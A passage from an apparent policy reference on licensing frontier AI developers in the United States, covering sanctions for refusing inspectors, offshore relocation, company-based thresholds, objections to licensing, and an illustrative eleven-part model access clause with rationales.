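Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, takes this as evidence that the treatment of Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to other developers. That seems plausible, although OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step toward wider availability.

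Because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration, other companies may have concluded from the episode that the penalty depends on whether the President likes them. A developer that believes it has his favor would then have little reason to admit inspectors.

A licensing law could make the penalty more predictable by naming limited sanctions in advance:

| Limit on | What the developer loses | Main weakness |
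|---|---|---|
| **New training runs** | Its next model | Inspectors may struggle to tell a banned run from permitted research |
| **New releases** | Income from its next model | It can keep using the model internally |
| **Internal use** | Help from its best model in research and coding | Almost impossible to check from outside |
| **Computing power** | Room to grow | Cloud companies have to cooperate |

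Limits on releases and new training runs seem the most believable, because existing customers would keep their service. They resemble the caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing. A regulator could also enforce a limit on computing power through the company that runs the data centers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests licensing data centers as well as developers. OpenAI, for example, could then train a frontier model only in a data center that Microsoft was licensed to run, and Microsoft would risk its license if it helped OpenAI evade a limit.

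Anthropic's draft bill would do little to help regulators if a firm refused them access. The government could ask a judge to halt a model only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a refusal would not prove either risk.

### Could a developer move abroad?

A developer that disliked the license could threaten to move abroad, but the largest ones would find this difficult. They would need new data centers, a great deal of electricity, staff willing to move, and advanced chips, whose export the United States controls. The Commerce Department is already trying to control who uses these chips abroad. According to Lau and colleagues, it issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers in other countries.

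Congress could also require a license to sell frontier AI in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. A company in another country would then have to admit inspectors or lose its American customers, as a foreign drug plant must. This would not work on a developer that posts its weights on the internet, because there is no shipment for border officers to detain. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would be mostly out of reach for the same reason. American developers would complain, with some justification, that only they had inspectors on site.

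### Developers already in business

The final claim is the easiest to defend. The Constitution lets Congress require licenses of people already working in a field, and there are few firms to license. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States, whereas the FDIC had to examine nearly 8,000 banks in three months. Qualified inspectors, however, would be scarce.

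Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Otherwise a company could claim a right to finish a training run already under way and ask for a hearing before the agency stopped it. No transition rule can reach models whose weights are already public.

### Objections to licensing itself

Some critics think a license could be lawful and still be a bad idea. Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. They warned that lawmakers often choose a tool that does not fit the harm, and that one regime cannot serve conflicting goals. A license meant to prevent catastrophes, protect jobs and keep markets open would have this second problem, and Jayapal's framework comes close to having it too.

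Smith supports licensing but concedes that excessive burdens could entrench a few powerful companies. He also notes that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning and that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Mark and Scher add that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Regulatory capture is another risk, because an inspector who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer may not want to annoy it.

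These objections mostly concern the power to approve models. Inspectors are a much smaller burden, since ten evaluators might cost about $5 million a year at the NRC's rates. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for decades by refusing them certificates, not by inspecting them. Congress could therefore give the agency broad access but little discretion over licenses, which would go to any developer that met basic security rules and admitted inspectors. This would also reduce the danger, raised by the Center for American Progress, that a President could secretly favor one company's model or one party's access to it.

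Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, with a threshold based on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research. Most bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used fewer and still outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Lawyers would also have to decide whether that total includes failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task for now is to learn what the risks are, including risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

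This approach suits inspectors because they would not have to prove that a particular model exceeded the threshold before asking about it. It may miss a small company that makes a breakthrough at low cost. The AI Kill Switch Act would use both kinds of test, covering systems built with more than $100 million in computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

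A company threshold does not remove the speech problem. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink partly because it fell on only a few large newspapers. Ball himself wants test cases to show that making and using frontier AI is protected expression, according to a quote in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

### A model access clause

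The clause below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any bill. Its numbers are open to argument.

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. No company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI development may train, release or internally use a frontier model without a license. | The duty to admit inspectors depends on this ban. It covers internal use because a developer may use a model for months before releasing it. |
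| 2. The duty to admit inspectors begins when a company applies. A company already in business may continue for 12 months if it applies and admits inspectors within 30 days. | Inspectors get in before the agency has finished its standards, and a late application gains nothing. |
| 3. The agency shall assign at least two resident inspectors to each licensee. They may enter whenever work on frontier models is under way, with the same access as employees who do that work. | No statute sets a minimum number of resident inspectors for reactors, so the NRC could reduce it. A fixed presence also helps to meet the third *Burger* condition. |
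| 4. Inspectors may question staff and examine premises, systems, tests, records and work messages that bear on the safety or security of frontier models. They may not read customers' conversations or personnel files. | The limits make the search easier to defend. Work messages are the part most likely to fail in court, so Congress should make this line severable. |
| 5. The licensee may use only data centers whose owners have agreed to admit the inspectors. | Developers often rent their computing power. The FAA's access to suppliers' factories serves the same purpose. |
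| 6. Inspectors may test models on the licensee's systems but may not copy the weights. | This protects the developer's property and avoids creating another copy for thieves to steal. |
| 7. The agency shall keep trade secrets confidential. Showing it a document does not waive legal privilege. | Banks had to wait for Congress to add this protection. |
| 8. The agency may not use a license or an inspection to favor or suppress a viewpoint. | A developer could cite this line in court if officials tried to punish its opinions. |
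| 9. A licensee that objects to an inspection shall preserve the relevant records and put its objection to an administrative judge, who shall decide within 48 hours. | This gives the developer the hearing that *Patel* requires if AI is not closely regulated. It costs the inspectors two days. |
| 10. If the licensee loses and still refuses, the agency shall suspend its new training runs and releases until it complies. The suspension continues during an appeal unless a court lifts it. | Refusal is enough by itself, so the agency does not need evidence of danger that only an inspection could supply. "Shall" leaves less room for favoritism. |
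| 11. If a court requires a warrant, the agency may seek one without notice by showing that the inspection follows its published plan. | The agency can continue inspecting even if it loses the argument about *Burger*. |
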